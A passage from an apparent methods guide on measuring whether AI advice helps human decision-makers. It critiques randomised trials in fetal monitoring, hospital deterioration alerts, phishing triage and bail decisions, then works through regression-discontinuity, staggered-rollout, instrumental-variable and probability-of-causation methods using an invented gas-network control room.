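Devoe (2025), in *Generational Leaps in Intrapartum Fetal Surveillance*, questions the result because the same staff cared for women with and without alerts, so seeing the alerts may have taught them to read other traces better. He adds that staff may have performed better because they knew researchers were studying them. R. Keith, apparently the Robert Keith who co-wrote the trial report, also criticised the design in a letter to *The Lancet*, calling the flaw "foreseen" in the title. Frasch, Boylan and colleagues (2017) cite the letter in a commentary also titled *Computerised interpretation of fetal heart rate during labour (INFANT)*.

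Brocklehurst and colleagues had foreseen this objection. They reply that some clinicians are inherently poor at recognising patterns, so exposure to the alerts would not train them and the software should still have helped them. The trial didn't test this assumption.

The trial's confidence interval shows how much learning the objection requires. Suppose that alerts really cut poor outcomes by 30%, and that staff carried a share *s* of this benefit over to women without alerts. The trial would then find a risk ratio of

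0.70 ÷ (1 − 0.30*s*).

This reaches 0.82, the bottom of the interval, only if *s* is about one-half, meaning staff learned about half of what the alerts could teach them, and it reaches 1 only if they learned all of it. Learning half isn't absurd, because a typical labour produced nine alerts and each was a labelled example. So if the objection is right, a moderate benefit is still possible, but only if staff learned a great deal from the alerts.

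If staff learned gradually, the alerts should have helped most in each unit's first months, before the two groups converged. Analysing the results by date could test this, but the researchers planned subgroup analyses for twins, slow-growing babies, the mother's body-mass index and the maternity unit. Comparing the results with earlier years doesn't show whether staff learned, either. Deaths in the whole trial were well below the earlier estimate (0.3 per 1,000 babies instead of about 1), which might mean care had improved in both groups. But poor outcomes of all kinds were more than twice as common as expected, so the earlier estimates were unreliable.

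The case reviews are better evidence against the objection. If most preventable harm came after staff had recognised a problem, better recognition could not have prevented much of it in either group. This evidence is limited because the panel reviewed only 71 of these babies and could not tell how often staff responded correctly in the thousands of labours that went well.

### A risk score in 74 hospital units

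Randomising whole wards keeps most nurses in one group. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) did this in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, which tested the system that predicts deterioration from how nurses keep their records. They randomly assigned 74 wards and intensive care units in four American hospitals, 37 to show CONCERN's score and 37 to continue without it. In units with the score, nurses and doctors saw a green, yellow or red icon beside each patient's name, updated hourly. The trial ran for a year in each of two hospital groups between 2020 and 2022 and included 60,893 hospital stays.

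The researchers reported hazard ratios, which compare how quickly events occur in two groups. A ratio of 0.644 means patients in units with the score died at a rate 35.6% lower than patients in units without it.

| First event during the stay | Score shown (33,024 stays) | No score (27,869 stays) | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Death | 181 | 265 | 0.644 (0.532–0.778) |
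| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.925 (0.861–0.993) |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.249 (1.093–1.426) |

Cardiac arrests and readmissions within 30 days did not differ significantly. Rossetti and colleagues also report that hospital stays were 11.2% shorter with the score, although the average stay they give with it (157.9 hours) is 8.6% shorter than the average without it (172.7 hours).

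A fall of a third in deaths is a large effect for an icon on a list, and there are several reasons to doubt its size. The most serious is that the score may have affected which patients were counted. The trial excluded patients who had asked not to be resuscitated, or who had moved to comfort care, if the order came before any of the trial's outcomes. Those orders could come after the patient had entered a trial unit. For example, a red icon might prompt a doctor to discuss resuscitation with a dying patient a day earlier, and if the patient declined it, the death would be excluded from the analysis. In a unit without the score, the same patient might die before anyone had that conversation, and the death would count.

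A small number of such cases could account for the difference. At the death rate in units without the score, the units with it would have had about 314 deaths, 133 more than they recorded. Those 133 would be less than 1% of the 18,156 stays the researchers excluded for all reasons. There is no evidence that this happened, but researchers could check by counting every death, with or without such an order.

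The counts of 181 and 265 deaths also leave out some deaths among the included patients. A death counted only if it was the patient's first recorded event. If staff moved a patient unexpectedly to intensive care and the patient died there, the analysis counted only the transfer. Units with the score had about 58 more of these transfers than they would have had at the other units' rate. Even if all 58 patients later died, their deaths would account for less than half of the 133, so the uncounted deaths can explain only part of the result.

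The units also differed by chance. Nine intensive care units had the score and 12 did not, and patients in intensive care are more likely to die. The researchers adjusted for whether a patient was in intensive care, age, sex, race, ethnicity, hospital group and long-term illnesses, but not for how acutely ill patients were on arrival or each unit's death rate before the trial. One intensive care unit may treat far sicker patients than another, and the pandemic could have increased such differences if hospitals concentrated Covid patients in certain units. A company that randomises control rooms could reduce this problem by pairing rooms with similar fault rates and choosing one of each pair at random.

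Differences between units should also widen the confidence interval, but the published interval is almost exactly what one would calculate from 181 and 265 deaths if every death were independent. Rossetti and colleagues say that they allowed for similarities between patients in the same unit. With an average of 823 stays per unit, however, even a tiny intra-cluster correlation matters:

| Intra-cluster correlation | Approximate 95% interval for the hazard ratio |
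|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.53–0.78 |
| 0.001 | 0.50–0.83 |
| 0.0055 | 0.41–1.00 |

A correlation of 0.001 would mean that units' death rates typically differed from the 0.7% average by about 0.3 percentage points. That seems quite possible, and the result would still show a benefit. This check is rough, because patients moved between units and the adjustments may have removed some of the correlation. But it suggests that the result is less certain than the published interval implies.

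It is also unclear how the score could have saved so many people. The 58 extra transfers to intensive care could explain some of the benefit, but if 133 fewer patients died, most must have survived for another reason, perhaps because doctors treated them sooner on the wards. The trial's outcomes did not include how often staff opened the score's details, called for help or changed a treatment, so nobody can trace the effect from the icon to the patient the way Brocklehurst and colleagues could with their alerts.

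The two results can both be right. The software in INFANT gave staff information about a trace they were already watching, whereas CONCERN passed nurses' concern on to doctors, so it had more potential to help. It is still too early to be certain that CONCERN cuts deaths by a third, and a smaller benefit is more plausible.

### A test queue of suspicious emails

Security analysts review emails that employees have reported as possible phishing, which are attempts to trick them into giving away passwords or opening harmful files. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested an AI agent that classifies these emails and explains its verdicts. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent and ran the trial.

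The trial used a test queue, not live work. Bono recruited 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft and gave each of them 25 emails on a survey platform. The emails were real ones that Microsoft employees had reported, but nothing happened to anyone if an analyst got one wrong. Analysts earned more for being fast and accurate. Bono assigned them at random to three groups:

- 52 analysts saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
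- 59 saw the emails that the agent called malicious first, but did not know that an agent had sorted them.
- 56 saw the sorted queue with the agent's verdicts and explanations, and knew how often each kind of verdict was right.

The agent had classified all 93 emails in the collection correctly, so Bono reversed some of its verdicts and attached a plausible explanation to each. Each queue of 25 emails contained one harmless email labeled malicious and one malicious email labeled harmless, so the agent was right about the other 23. The table compares analysts who saw the verdicts with those who had no agent.

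| Agent's verdict | Analysts' result | With verdicts | Without agent | Difference |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "Malicious", correct | Called it malicious | 88% | 82% | 6 points |
| "Harmless", correct | Called it harmless | 86% | 65% | 21 points |
| "Malicious", planted error | Wrongly called it malicious | 54% | 48% | 6 points |
| "Harmless", planted error | Wrongly called it harmless | 46% | 17% | 29 points |

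Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's "malicious" verdicts, because they followed the wrong ones only slightly more often than analysts without an agent made the same mistake. They also spent about 50% longer on malicious emails. But each analyst saw only one planted error of this kind, and the groups were small. The true error rate with the agent could plausibly be anywhere from 13 percentage points lower to 25 points higher than without it, so a substantial rise in commission errors remains possible.

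The wrong "harmless" verdicts had a much clearer effect, raising misses from 17% to 46%. This 29-point increase is about the same as the one Lyell and colleagues found among medical students when the prescribing software gave no warning. The participants here were working professionals who knew that one in 20 "harmless" verdicts was wrong.

In a queue with five malicious emails, analysts caught about 4.1 on average with or without the agent's verdicts, because the verdicts led to about as many extra misses as extra catches. False alarms fell from about 7.1 to 3.2 per queue. The agent alone would have caught four malicious emails and raised one false alarm. So the advice improved the analysts' performance, but they added very little to what an agent this accurate could do alone.

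Bono's headline results are much more impressive, with up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails caught per minute and a 77% improvement in a combined score for catching malicious emails and avoiding false alarms. These figures are for a way of working that no one in the trial used, in which the agent closes every email it considers harmless and analysts review only the rest. Bono calculated them by combining the analysts' decisions on the emails the agent had flagged with the agent's decisions on the others.

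The figure of 6.5 also assumes that the agent makes no mistakes. The gain falls to 3.1 times if one email in five is malicious, the agent catches 80% of the malicious emails, and its "malicious" verdicts are right 80% of the time. Bono estimates that in both cases the verdicts and explanations account for only 17% of the gain and the shorter queue accounts for the rest, so the headline figure mainly reflects automation rather than advice.

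The safety of the shorter queue depends on how many malicious emails the agent closes. Bono asked whether detection would stay within about three percentage points of what analysts achieve unaided. With the less accurate agent, his adjusted estimate was four points below the unaided rate, and the difference was not statistically significant. He takes this to mean that analysts gain speed without losing protection, but a trial this small could easily have missed a loss larger than three points. In the invented control room, the same arrangement would let the adviser close 37,320 events a year without human review, including 64 faults that operators would have caught unaided.

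### Court decisions that moved towards the advice

The Dane County bail trial followed the path from advice to decision to outcome more fully than any of the monitoring trials above, although a judge deciding on bail does not watch a running system. Court staff numbered the cases in order of arrival and gave the judge the computer-generated recommendation if the last digit was even, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). This is nearly as good as a random draw, but anyone who knows the rule can predict the next assignment.

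Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The rise in agreement of 5.6 percentage points had a standard error of 2.0, so the true rise was probably between about 2 and 10 points. The judge demanded cash bail in 25.2% of cases without the recommendation and 25.6% with it. The advice therefore seems to have changed which people had to pay bail, but hardly changed how many did.

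The changed decisions were no more accurate, and the numbers of needless bail decisions and mistaken releases did not change significantly. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no sign that the recommendation made the judge better at knowing when to override it. They found that showing the recommendation would help only in some cases involving people with many risk factors. Showing it only in those cases would have reduced errors about new crimes by about one case in 100, compared with never showing it.

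The final results were similar. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that among people with the second-highest risk score for new crimes, 45% were released without cash bail when the recommendation was available and 58% when it was not. But among all defendants, 28% of those with a recommendation were later arrested for a new crime, compared with 27% of those without. Neither this difference nor those in missed court dates, violent crimes and days in jail were significant.

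Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The scores may have distinguished poorly between risky defendants and others, since people with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. Or bail may do little to change behaviour. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of defendants would commit an offence or miss court if released without bail but not if they had to pay. If the advice changed about six decisions in every 100 cases, and 5% of those defendants responded to bail, it could change about three outcomes in every 1,000 cases, which is far too few for this trial to detect.

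Better predictions would solve the problem if the first explanation is right, but no adviser could solve it if the second is, because the decision it was advising on had hardly any effect. INFANT may have had a similar problem if the harm came mainly from what staff did after recognising an abnormality.

In Dane County, the prosecution and defence lawyers also saw the recommendation, so some of its effect may have come from their arguments. A defence lawyer could also have told a client about it, which would break the assumption that advice affects outcomes only through the judge. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, in Utah, that did not involve lawyers. In 9,855 first arrests, judges decided from written files, without a hearing. The paper's figures imply that agreement with the recommendation rose from about 42% to 48%, almost the same increase as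 in Dane County. Within two years, about 16% of defendants whose judges did not see the recommendation were arrested for a new offence, compared with 17% of those whose judges did, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Imai and colleagues argue that a risk score is the wrong basis for deciding when to intervene, because it predicts only what will happen if nobody does. They divide cases into four types. In a gas network, these would be the pipes that will hold whether or not a crew comes, those that will fail only if nobody comes, those that will fail whatever the crew does, and the few that will fail only because the crew digs beside them. An adviser that predicts failures perfectly will recommend action both on pipes that a crew can save and on pipes it can't, without distinguishing between them.

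So far we have assumed that acting on a real fault in the invented control room always prevents a failure. Operators who follow half of the advice they disagree with then have 40 fewer failures a year. If a crew's visit prevents only one failure in four, the same change in decisions prevents 10 a year, and a trial would need about 16 times as many faults to detect the effect on failures.

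## Estimate the effect when advice cannot be withheld at random

Managers often refuse to let advice be assigned at random. In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) give cost, technical difficulty and ethical concerns as the usual reasons in hospitals.

The ethical objection to withholding advice rests on the assumption that the advice helps, which the company is trying to find out. The alerts in INFANT made no detectable difference across 47,000 births. Gallo and colleagues cite a review that found only one trial randomising individual patients to an automated early-warning score, and that trial found no significant effect on transfers to intensive care. Giving every operator advice from an untested system is also a risk, and the company learns less from it than from withholding the advice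 at random.

The objection is stronger if good trials elsewhere have already shown a benefit, or if operators have used the advice for years and might now do worse without it than they did before they had it. The technical objection holds if the software can't log a recommendation without displaying it, so a company should ask for hidden logging before it signs the contract. When randomising is impossible, four other designs can give an estimate.

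| Design | Estimate | Assumption | Check | Where the answer applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert threshold | Jump in failures at the score where the recommendation changes | Nothing else changes at that score | Events do not bunch on one side, and there was no jump before launch | Events close to the threshold |
| Staggered start | Change at sites that have started, minus change at sites still waiting | Without the adviser, both would have changed equally | Both groups moved together before the first start | Sites that start while others are waiting |
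| Time series with a comparison series | Failures after launch, minus the number the comparison series predicts | The two series would have kept their old relationship | The method finds no effect at a false launch date | The room studied, in the period after launch |
| Chance assignment to operators | Difference in failures between operators who follow advice more and less, divided by the difference in how often they follow it | These operators differ in nothing else that affects failures | The two groups do equally well with the advice hidden | Events where the decision depends on who is on duty |

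### Events just above and just below an alert threshold

Suppose the adviser in the invented gas-network control room gives each event a risk score from 0 to 100. It recommends "act" at 50 or above and "dismiss" below 50, and operators see only the recommendation. An event that scores 49.9 is practically the same as one that scores 50.1, so if the failure rate changes abruptly at 50, the change in recommendation is the likely cause. Statisticians call this comparison around a cutoff a *regression discontinuity* design.

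The evaluator plots the share of events that end in failure against the score, fits one line to the events just below 50 and another to those just above, and measures the gap between the lines at 50. In the table, operators follow half of the advice they disagree with, and every missed fault leads to a failure.

| Score (invented control room) | Recommendation | Real faults | Faults missed | Events ending in failure |
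|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 48 | Dismiss | 4.0% | 60% | 2.40% |
| 49 | Dismiss | 4.5% | 60% | 2.70% |
| Just below 50 | Dismiss | 5.0% | 60% | 3.00% |
| 50 | Act | 5.0% | 10% | 0.50% |
| 51 | Act | 5.5% | 10% | 0.55% |
| 52 | Act | 6.0% | 10% | 0.60% |

The gap at the threshold is 3.0 − 0.5 = 2.5 percentage points. Comparing the averages on each side would give 2.7 − 0.55 = 2.15 points, which is too small because events above the threshold are riskier to begin with. Fitting lines corrects this but roughly doubles the margin of error. With 400 events a year on each side, the company would need about four years of data for an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

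The gap of 2.5 points combines the benefit of one recommendation with the harm of the other. With the advice hidden, operators would miss 20% of the faults, so 1.0% of events at the threshold would end in failure. The "act" recommendation lowers that rate by 0.5 points, and the "dismiss" recommendation just below the threshold raises it by 2.0. Four-fifths of the gap is therefore harm caused by automation bias, and an evaluator who read the whole gap as failures prevented by the adviser would count that harm as a benefit. To separate the two, the evaluator needs the failure rate at the same score with no advice on the screen, perhaps from a period before launch.

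Now suppose the screen also shows the raw score. Operators have little reason to treat a 49 differently from a 50, whatever the recommendation. If they miss 35% of faults both just below and just above the threshold, 1.75% of events end in failure on each side. The evaluator finds no gap and reports no effect, although failures are 0.75 percentage points more common than they would be with the advice hidden.

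Operators who see the score may also be able to change it. An operator worried about an event at 49 could have the adviser rescore it after each new reading until it reaches 50. Worrying events would then collect just above the threshold, and the two sides would no longer be alike. If 40 events a year crossed over, there would be 360 just below and 440 just above, a difference that chance would rarely produce. An evaluator should look for this bunching and compare the age of the pipes, the time of day and the operators' experience on the two sides.

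### Accurate predictions in Wisconsin schools

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton et al., 2023) uses a threshold to study a system that predicts which pupils will finish high school on time. The system gives each pupil a score and a label of low, moderate or high risk. Its predictions in eighth grade, the last year before high school, ranked pupils well. About 97% of pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk pupils and fewer than 70% of high-risk pupils.

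If the label works, schools help the pupils who receive it, and more of them graduate than otherwise would. Perdomo and colleagues compared 1,888 pupils whose adjusted scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, lay within 0.01 of the cut-off between moderate and high risk. They estimated that the high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6), so it may have helped a great deal or not at all. Pupils did not bunch on either side of the cut-off, and the two groups had similar backgrounds. Perdomo and colleagues say the width of the score band made little difference to the result, but the estimate fell to 2.4 points when they doubled the width and rose to 5.7 when they halved it.

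Schools could see the raw score as well as the label, and typically ranked pupils by the score. A counsellor working down such a list would treat pupils just above and just below the cut-off almost alike, so the study could have missed a benefit from the list as a whole. Perdomo and colleagues tested for such a benefit by checking whether the predictions carried any information about graduation beyond the pupils' own characteristics. They found none, but the test works only if the predictions vary partly at random, which is doubtful here because the variation came from retraining the model each year.

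Accurate predictions may have achieved little because schools did not know what to do with them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that schools received no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what they did. Perdomo and colleagues also describe a one-year trial of an early-warning system in 73 schools in other states, which found a small fall in chronic absence but no effect on the other outcomes it measured. The trial shows that an education department can randomise such a system.

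Greater accuracy might not help much either. Perdomo and colleagues built one model from data on individual pupils, schools and districts, and another from data on schools and districts alone. Among the 11% of pupils each model ranked most at risk, the on-time graduation rate was 61% for the first model and 68% for the second. Both groups had plenty of room for improvement, so Perdomo and colleagues argue that the same help would do about as much good in either. They think the main difficulty is finding help that works. Similarly, a gas company with no crew to send gains little from ranking its leaks more accurately.

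### A hospital alert at a score of 65

Gallo and colleagues used the same design at Stanford Hospital, where the Epic Deterioration Index scores patients from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. A score of 65 triggers an alert for the patient's nurse and doctor to meet and work through a checklist. The researchers analysed about 950 patients whose highest score was within seven points of 65. At the threshold, the alert reduced the share of patients who had an emergency-team call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). The estimated change in deaths was close to zero (−0.4 points, interval −6.4 to 5.6).

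The usual checks revealed no problem. Patients' scores did not bunch at the threshold of 65, and neither age nor rates of long-term illness jumped there. Gallo and colleagues also repeated the analysis on patients whose scores the staff could not see, and found no significant jump. But the interval for the main result included zero once they included patients more than nine points from the threshold.

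The result is harder to interpret because emergency calls and transfers are partly staff decisions. A bedside meeting might replace a call to the emergency team without making the patient any better. The researchers also classified patients by their highest score, which the alert itself could affect by prompting treatment before the score rose further. They saw no sign of this, but a control room could avoid the problem by using each event's first score. The estimate covers the combined effect of the alert, the meeting and the checklist, and only for patients with scores near 65, so it does not show the effect on a patient who scored 90.

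### Sites that start on different dates

A company with several control rooms can seldom introduce AI advice in all of them at once, so some rooms will have to wait even if no trial is planned. Drawing lots for the order would make the rollout the randomised staggered introduction described earlier. If managers choose the order instead, the evaluator can still compare changes in the rooms that receive the advice with changes over the same dates in the rooms still waiting.

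Suppose the invented company has a second control room that starts a year after the first. In the first room's first year with the adviser, missed faults fall from 160 to 120. In the second room, which is still waiting, they fall from 150 to 140. The estimated effect is

(120 − 160) − (140 − 150) = −30.

The calculation allows for the rooms starting from different levels, but it assumes that the first room would also have missed ten fewer faults without the adviser. An evaluator can plot missed faults over several earlier years to see whether they changed by similar amounts in the rooms. If the first room was already improving faster before it got the adviser, the assumption is doubtful.

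Rooms that already use the adviser make poor comparisons for rooms that start later. Suppose the second room gets the adviser in the following year and its misses fall from 140 to 110, while the first room's misses rise from 120 to 130 because operators have stopped checking. Using the first room as the comparison gives −30 − 10 = −40, which overstates the adviser's benefit in the second room by ten misses because it did harm in the first.

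*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports on a much larger staggered start, at 19 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in California. A model scored ward patients every hour and raised an alert when the risk of deterioration within 12 hours reached 8%. Ward staff did not see the alert. A nurse working remotely reviewed the patient's record, then contacted an emergency-team nurse at the hospital, who assessed the patient and called the doctor.

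The researchers calculated when the model would have raised alerts at hospitals that had not yet started using it, then compared 15,487 hospital stays with a real alert to 28,462 stays that would have had one. After they adjusted for the hospital, the date and how ill the patients were, the risk of dying within 30 days of the alert was 16% lower where the system was running (relative risk 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90).

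Comparing patients with the same alert score is much better than comparing those who had alerts with those who didn't. Patients also entered the analysis at their first alert, so a later decision about resuscitation should not have removed a death from the count, although it might have in the CONCERN trial.

The order in which the hospitals started is a weaker part of the design. The three with the most expected deaths and emergencies went first, in random order, but managers chose the order of the other 16 on operational and geographic grounds. Hospitals that were ready for the programme may also have been improving in other ways. The comparison group included patients from the year before the first hospital started, so the result depends partly on how the study modelled changes over time. The model also treated the programme's effect as constant. If the effect grew or faded with use, hospitals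 that had already started could have distorted the estimate, as the first control room did in the invented example. Gallo and colleagues class the study as vulnerable to bias. That seems somewhat harsh, given the comparison with hospitals still waiting to start, but using only those hospitals on the same dates as the comparison group would be more convincing.

Even if the 16% estimate were unbiased, it would measure the effect of the whole programme, not just the predictions. Hospitals with the programme had emergency-team nurses on duty at all hours, with no regular patients of their own. Kaiser Permanente (2020) attributes the better outcomes partly to new ways of working and close collaboration among staff. The extra nurses might have produced some of the benefit even if they had chosen patients by a simpler method.

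Escobar and colleagues also analysed deaths and lengths of stay among patients who had no alert, because staff responding to alerts may have less time for other patients. A gas company should likewise analyse the outcomes of unflagged faults, since a crew attending a flagged leak cannot attend another fault at the same time.

### A long record and an unaffected comparison series

A company with one control room cannot compare it with a room still waiting for the adviser, but it may be able to use events that the adviser does not cover. Suppose the operators in the invented example also handle valve alarms without advice. In the ten years before launch, they missed about 160 faults a year on the events that the adviser would later cover and about 50 a year on the valve alarms. In the year after launch, they missed 120 and 45. Misses on the valve alarms fell by 10%, so the evaluator would expect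 160 × 0.9 = 144 misses on the covered events without the adviser. The estimated effect is 144 − 120 = 24 fewer misses, while a simple before-and-after comparison gives 40.

This method assumes that, without the launch, both series would have changed by the same proportion. The evaluator can test it by pretending that the launch happened in an earlier year and checking that the method finds no effect. A long record also shows how much the two series normally diverge. Here the comparison series is too small for a precise answer. A count of 45 typically varies by about seven by chance, so the expected number of misses could easily have been from about 123 to 165.

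The adviser must also not affect the comparison series. If it saves operators time and they use that time to examine valve alarms more carefully, they will miss fewer of those alarms, and the method will subtract part of the adviser's benefit. If operators instead neglect valve alarms because nothing on the screen flags them, they will miss more, and the method will make the adviser look better than it is.

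*RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* (Perry, 2026) describes a study at RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital group, that shows why a comparison series matters. Eleven hospitals began sending alerts from the Epic Deterioration Index to their emergency teams. Among 23,132 high-risk patients, the death rate fell from 23.1% before the launch to 18.6% after it. The share of stays with an emergency-team call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, so staff evidently changed their behavior, though not necessarily because of the alerts.

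The researchers reported an 18% reduction in the odds of death after adjusting for patients' risk. The unadjusted figures imply a reduction of about 24%, because the odds fell from 0.231 ÷ 0.769 to 0.186 ÷ 0.814. Adjusting for measured differences between patients therefore removed about a quarter of the apparent improvement, and unmeasured differences might account for more of it.

The death rate among high-risk patients could also fall because of how they are defined, if the definition depends on the score. Suppose 231 of a hospital's 1,000 high-risk patients die, a rate of 23.1%. After training on the new tool, staff measure vital signs more often, and 300 milder cases briefly reach the high-risk range. If 11 of those patients die, the death rate falls to 242 ÷ 1,300, or 18.6%, although the hospital has saved nobody. Risk adjustment would remove some of this error. Counting deaths among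 all admitted patients would show whether any of the fall was real.

Becker's Hospital Review reported that when the group began validating the tool in February 2023, it was also introducing a new electronic records system, due to be complete in October 2024. Better records could have improved care without any alerts. RWJBarnabas Health credits a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the records and automatic calls to the emergency team. Perry mentions no comparison hospitals over the same period. Without them, a general fall in hospital deaths would also be a possible explanation.

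The group may be able to study this with data it already has. Its highest alert level starts at a score of 60, so researchers could compare patients whose scores peaked just below 60 with those whose scores peaked just above it on the same dates. Training, the new records system and any general trend would affect both sets of patients equally, so an abrupt difference at 60 would suggest that the alert had an effect. Finding no difference would be harder to interpret, because staff who could see the score might already be watching a patient at 59.

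### Operators who follow advice more or less often

In many control rooms, the next event goes to whichever operator is free. If that is effectively a matter of chance, and some operators follow advice much more than others, the evaluator can use those differences to estimate the effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues cite several studies that compare human decisions with algorithmic recommendations by using chance assignment to decision-makers who act at different rates.

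Suppose that half of the invented operators follow 75% of the advice they disagree with and the other half follow 25%. Each group handles 20,000 events a year, including 400 faults. The first group misses 50 faults and the second misses 70. The first group's decisions also match the advice on 1,424 more events. Dividing one difference by the other gives

(50 − 70) ÷ 1,424 = −0.014,

or about 1.4 fewer missed faults for every 100 extra recommendations followed. Statisticians call this an *instrumental variable* estimate. The evaluator compares everything that each group handled, including the events on which operators ignored the advice, because operators choose which advice to follow but not which events they receive.

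The estimate is wrong if the two groups differ in any other way that affects the outcome. Suppose the operators who follow advice most are newcomers, and their inexperience adds 20 misses. Both groups then miss 70 faults, and the advice seems to do nothing. The evaluator should check that the groups missed equal shares of faults during a period when neither saw the advice, and that they now receive the same mix of events. The mix will differ if a supervisor passes the difficult events to veterans.

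The calculation also assumes that the first group would follow any recommendation that the second group would follow. An evaluator can partly check this by comparing how often each group follows advice on each type of event. If the first group follows more "dismiss" recommendations but fewer "act" ones, a single figure for the effect of following advice makes no sense. Even when the assumption holds, the estimate applies only to recommendations that the first group would follow and the second would refuse, not to advice that every operator accepts or every operator rejects. With only 24 operators, the estimate would also be imprecise.

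A well-known study of TREWS, a sepsis alert system, used a weaker comparison. Adams and colleagues compared patients with sepsis whose alert a doctor or other provider confirmed within three hours with those whose alert nobody confirmed in that time. Deaths were 18.7% lower in the first group, according to Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*. Kennedy and Rudd (2022) discuss the study in *A sepsis early warning system is associated with improved patient outcomes*.

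All of these patients had an alert, so the figure is at most the effect of responding to it promptly, not the effect of having the system. Freethink also points out that a late response may be a sign of a small or overworked team, whose patients might have done worse with or without an alert. Adams and colleagues adjusted for many differences between patients, but hospital records may not show how busy a ward was at the time.

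Confirming an alert also means agreeing with it. A doctor who checked the patient immediately but wrongly ruled out sepsis would count as not having confirmed the alert in time. The comparison therefore mixes the speed of the response with the quality of the diagnosis. Patients with clear symptoms are also probably easier both to diagnose and to treat promptly. Kennedy and Rudd rightly call the result an association.

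Where a rota decides which doctor a patient gets, researchers could instead compare all patients of doctors who usually confirm alerts quickly with all patients of doctors who usually take longer. A busy night would then no longer put a patient in the "late" group. The quicker doctors might simply be better, but then their patients who never had an alert should also survive more often.

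## Decide whether the advice caused a particular incident

The designs described so far estimate the effect of advice over hundreds or thousands of events. After an accident, a regulator or a court wants to know about one event. Suppose an operator in the invented gas-network control room dismisses a pressure drop, a main ruptures, and the log shows that the adviser recommended "dismiss". Saying that the AI caused the rupture could mean that the advice was wrong, that the operator followed it, or that the rupture would not have happened without it. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

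| Claim | Evidence to collect |
|---|---|
| The advice was wrong | The exact screen, including blanks and the readings beside the recommendation; the adviser's software version; the true state of the pipe |
| The operator followed the advice | When the recommendation appeared and when the operator decided; which readings the operator checked; what the operator said at the time |
| The accident would not have happened without the advice | What colleagues without advice do with the same case; miss rates with advice shown and hidden; whether acting would have prevented the accident |

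The company has to save what the operator's screen showed during the incident, because engineers may later retrain the adviser, and it may then give a different recommendation for the same readings. The record should include when each recommendation appeared and when the operator acted, because an operator who dismissed the event at 3:02 cannot have been following a recommendation that appeared at 3:03.

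### The probability of necessity

A trial can show how often operators would have made the same mistake without the advice. The invented adviser wrongly recommends dismissing 80 real faults a year. Operators who follow half of the advice they disagree with miss 48 of these faults (60%), but would miss 16 (20%) if the advice were hidden.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the *probability of necessity* (PN) as the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without an earlier event, given that both did occur. Here, it is the probability that an operator who saw the wrong recommendation and missed the fault would have caught it with the recommendation hidden. A randomised comparison sets limits on this probability. If *p*₁ is the miss rate with the wrong advice shown, *p*₀ is the rate with it hidden, and *p*₁ is the higher of the two, then

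(*p*₁ − *p*₀) ÷ *p*₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(*p*₁, 1 − *p*₀) ÷ *p*₁.

In the invented room, the lower limit is (0.60 − 0.20) ÷ 0.60, or two-thirds, and the upper limit is 0.60 ÷ 0.60, or 1.

At most 16 of the 48 misses would have happened anyway, so the advice caused at least 32. It caused exactly 32 if a recommendation to dismiss never makes an operator act, an assumption Tian and Pearl call *monotonicity*. It could fail if some operators distrust the adviser and look harder at an event because it recommends dismissing it. They would then catch some of the 16 faults they would have missed alone, so fewer than 16 of the 48 misses would have happened anyway, and the advice would have caused more than 32.

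According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often treated a doubling of risk as the test of legal responsibility. The wrong advice triples the risk of a miss, so it meets this test. Tian and Pearl call the test conservative, because an exposure that less than doubles the risk may still have caused most of the cases that follow it. If the wrong advice raised misses only from 20% to 30%, the probability that it caused a particular miss could be anywhere from one-third to 1, and the trial could not show whether the advice was more likely than not the cause.

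The two-thirds lower limit is also only as reliable as the trial it comes from. A one-year trial that hid the advice on half of the 80 faults would find about 24 misses in the 40 faults with advice and 8 in the 40 without. The lower limit could then plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 83%.

Trial results can mislead in another way if operators normally choose when to look at the advice. Tian and Pearl illustrate this with an invented drug and numbers they admit are contrived. In a trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 without it, which suggests that the drug caused only one in eight of the deaths among those who took it. Outside the trial, 1,000 patients choose the drug and two die, while 1,000 decline it and 28 die. At the trial's death rate without the drug, 28 of these 2,000 patients would have died if none had taken it. The deaths among those who declined it account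 for all 28, so both of the patients who took the drug and died would have survived without it. A company whose operators open the advice only when they want it should likewise combine its trial results with records of ordinary use.

### From a class of incidents to one

The two-thirds figure describes, as a group, all the faults that operators miss after a wrong "dismiss" recommendation. In any single case, the operator either would or would not have caught the fault without the advice. An investigator can get a figure that better fits the single case by comparing it only with similar ones. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) shows that measuring other characteristics of the cases can narrow the limits. Suppose that 60 of the 80 faults produce clear readings and 20 produce faint ones.

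| Faults wrongly given "dismiss" (invented control room) | Number | Missed with advice hidden | Missed with advice shown | Share of misses that the advice caused |
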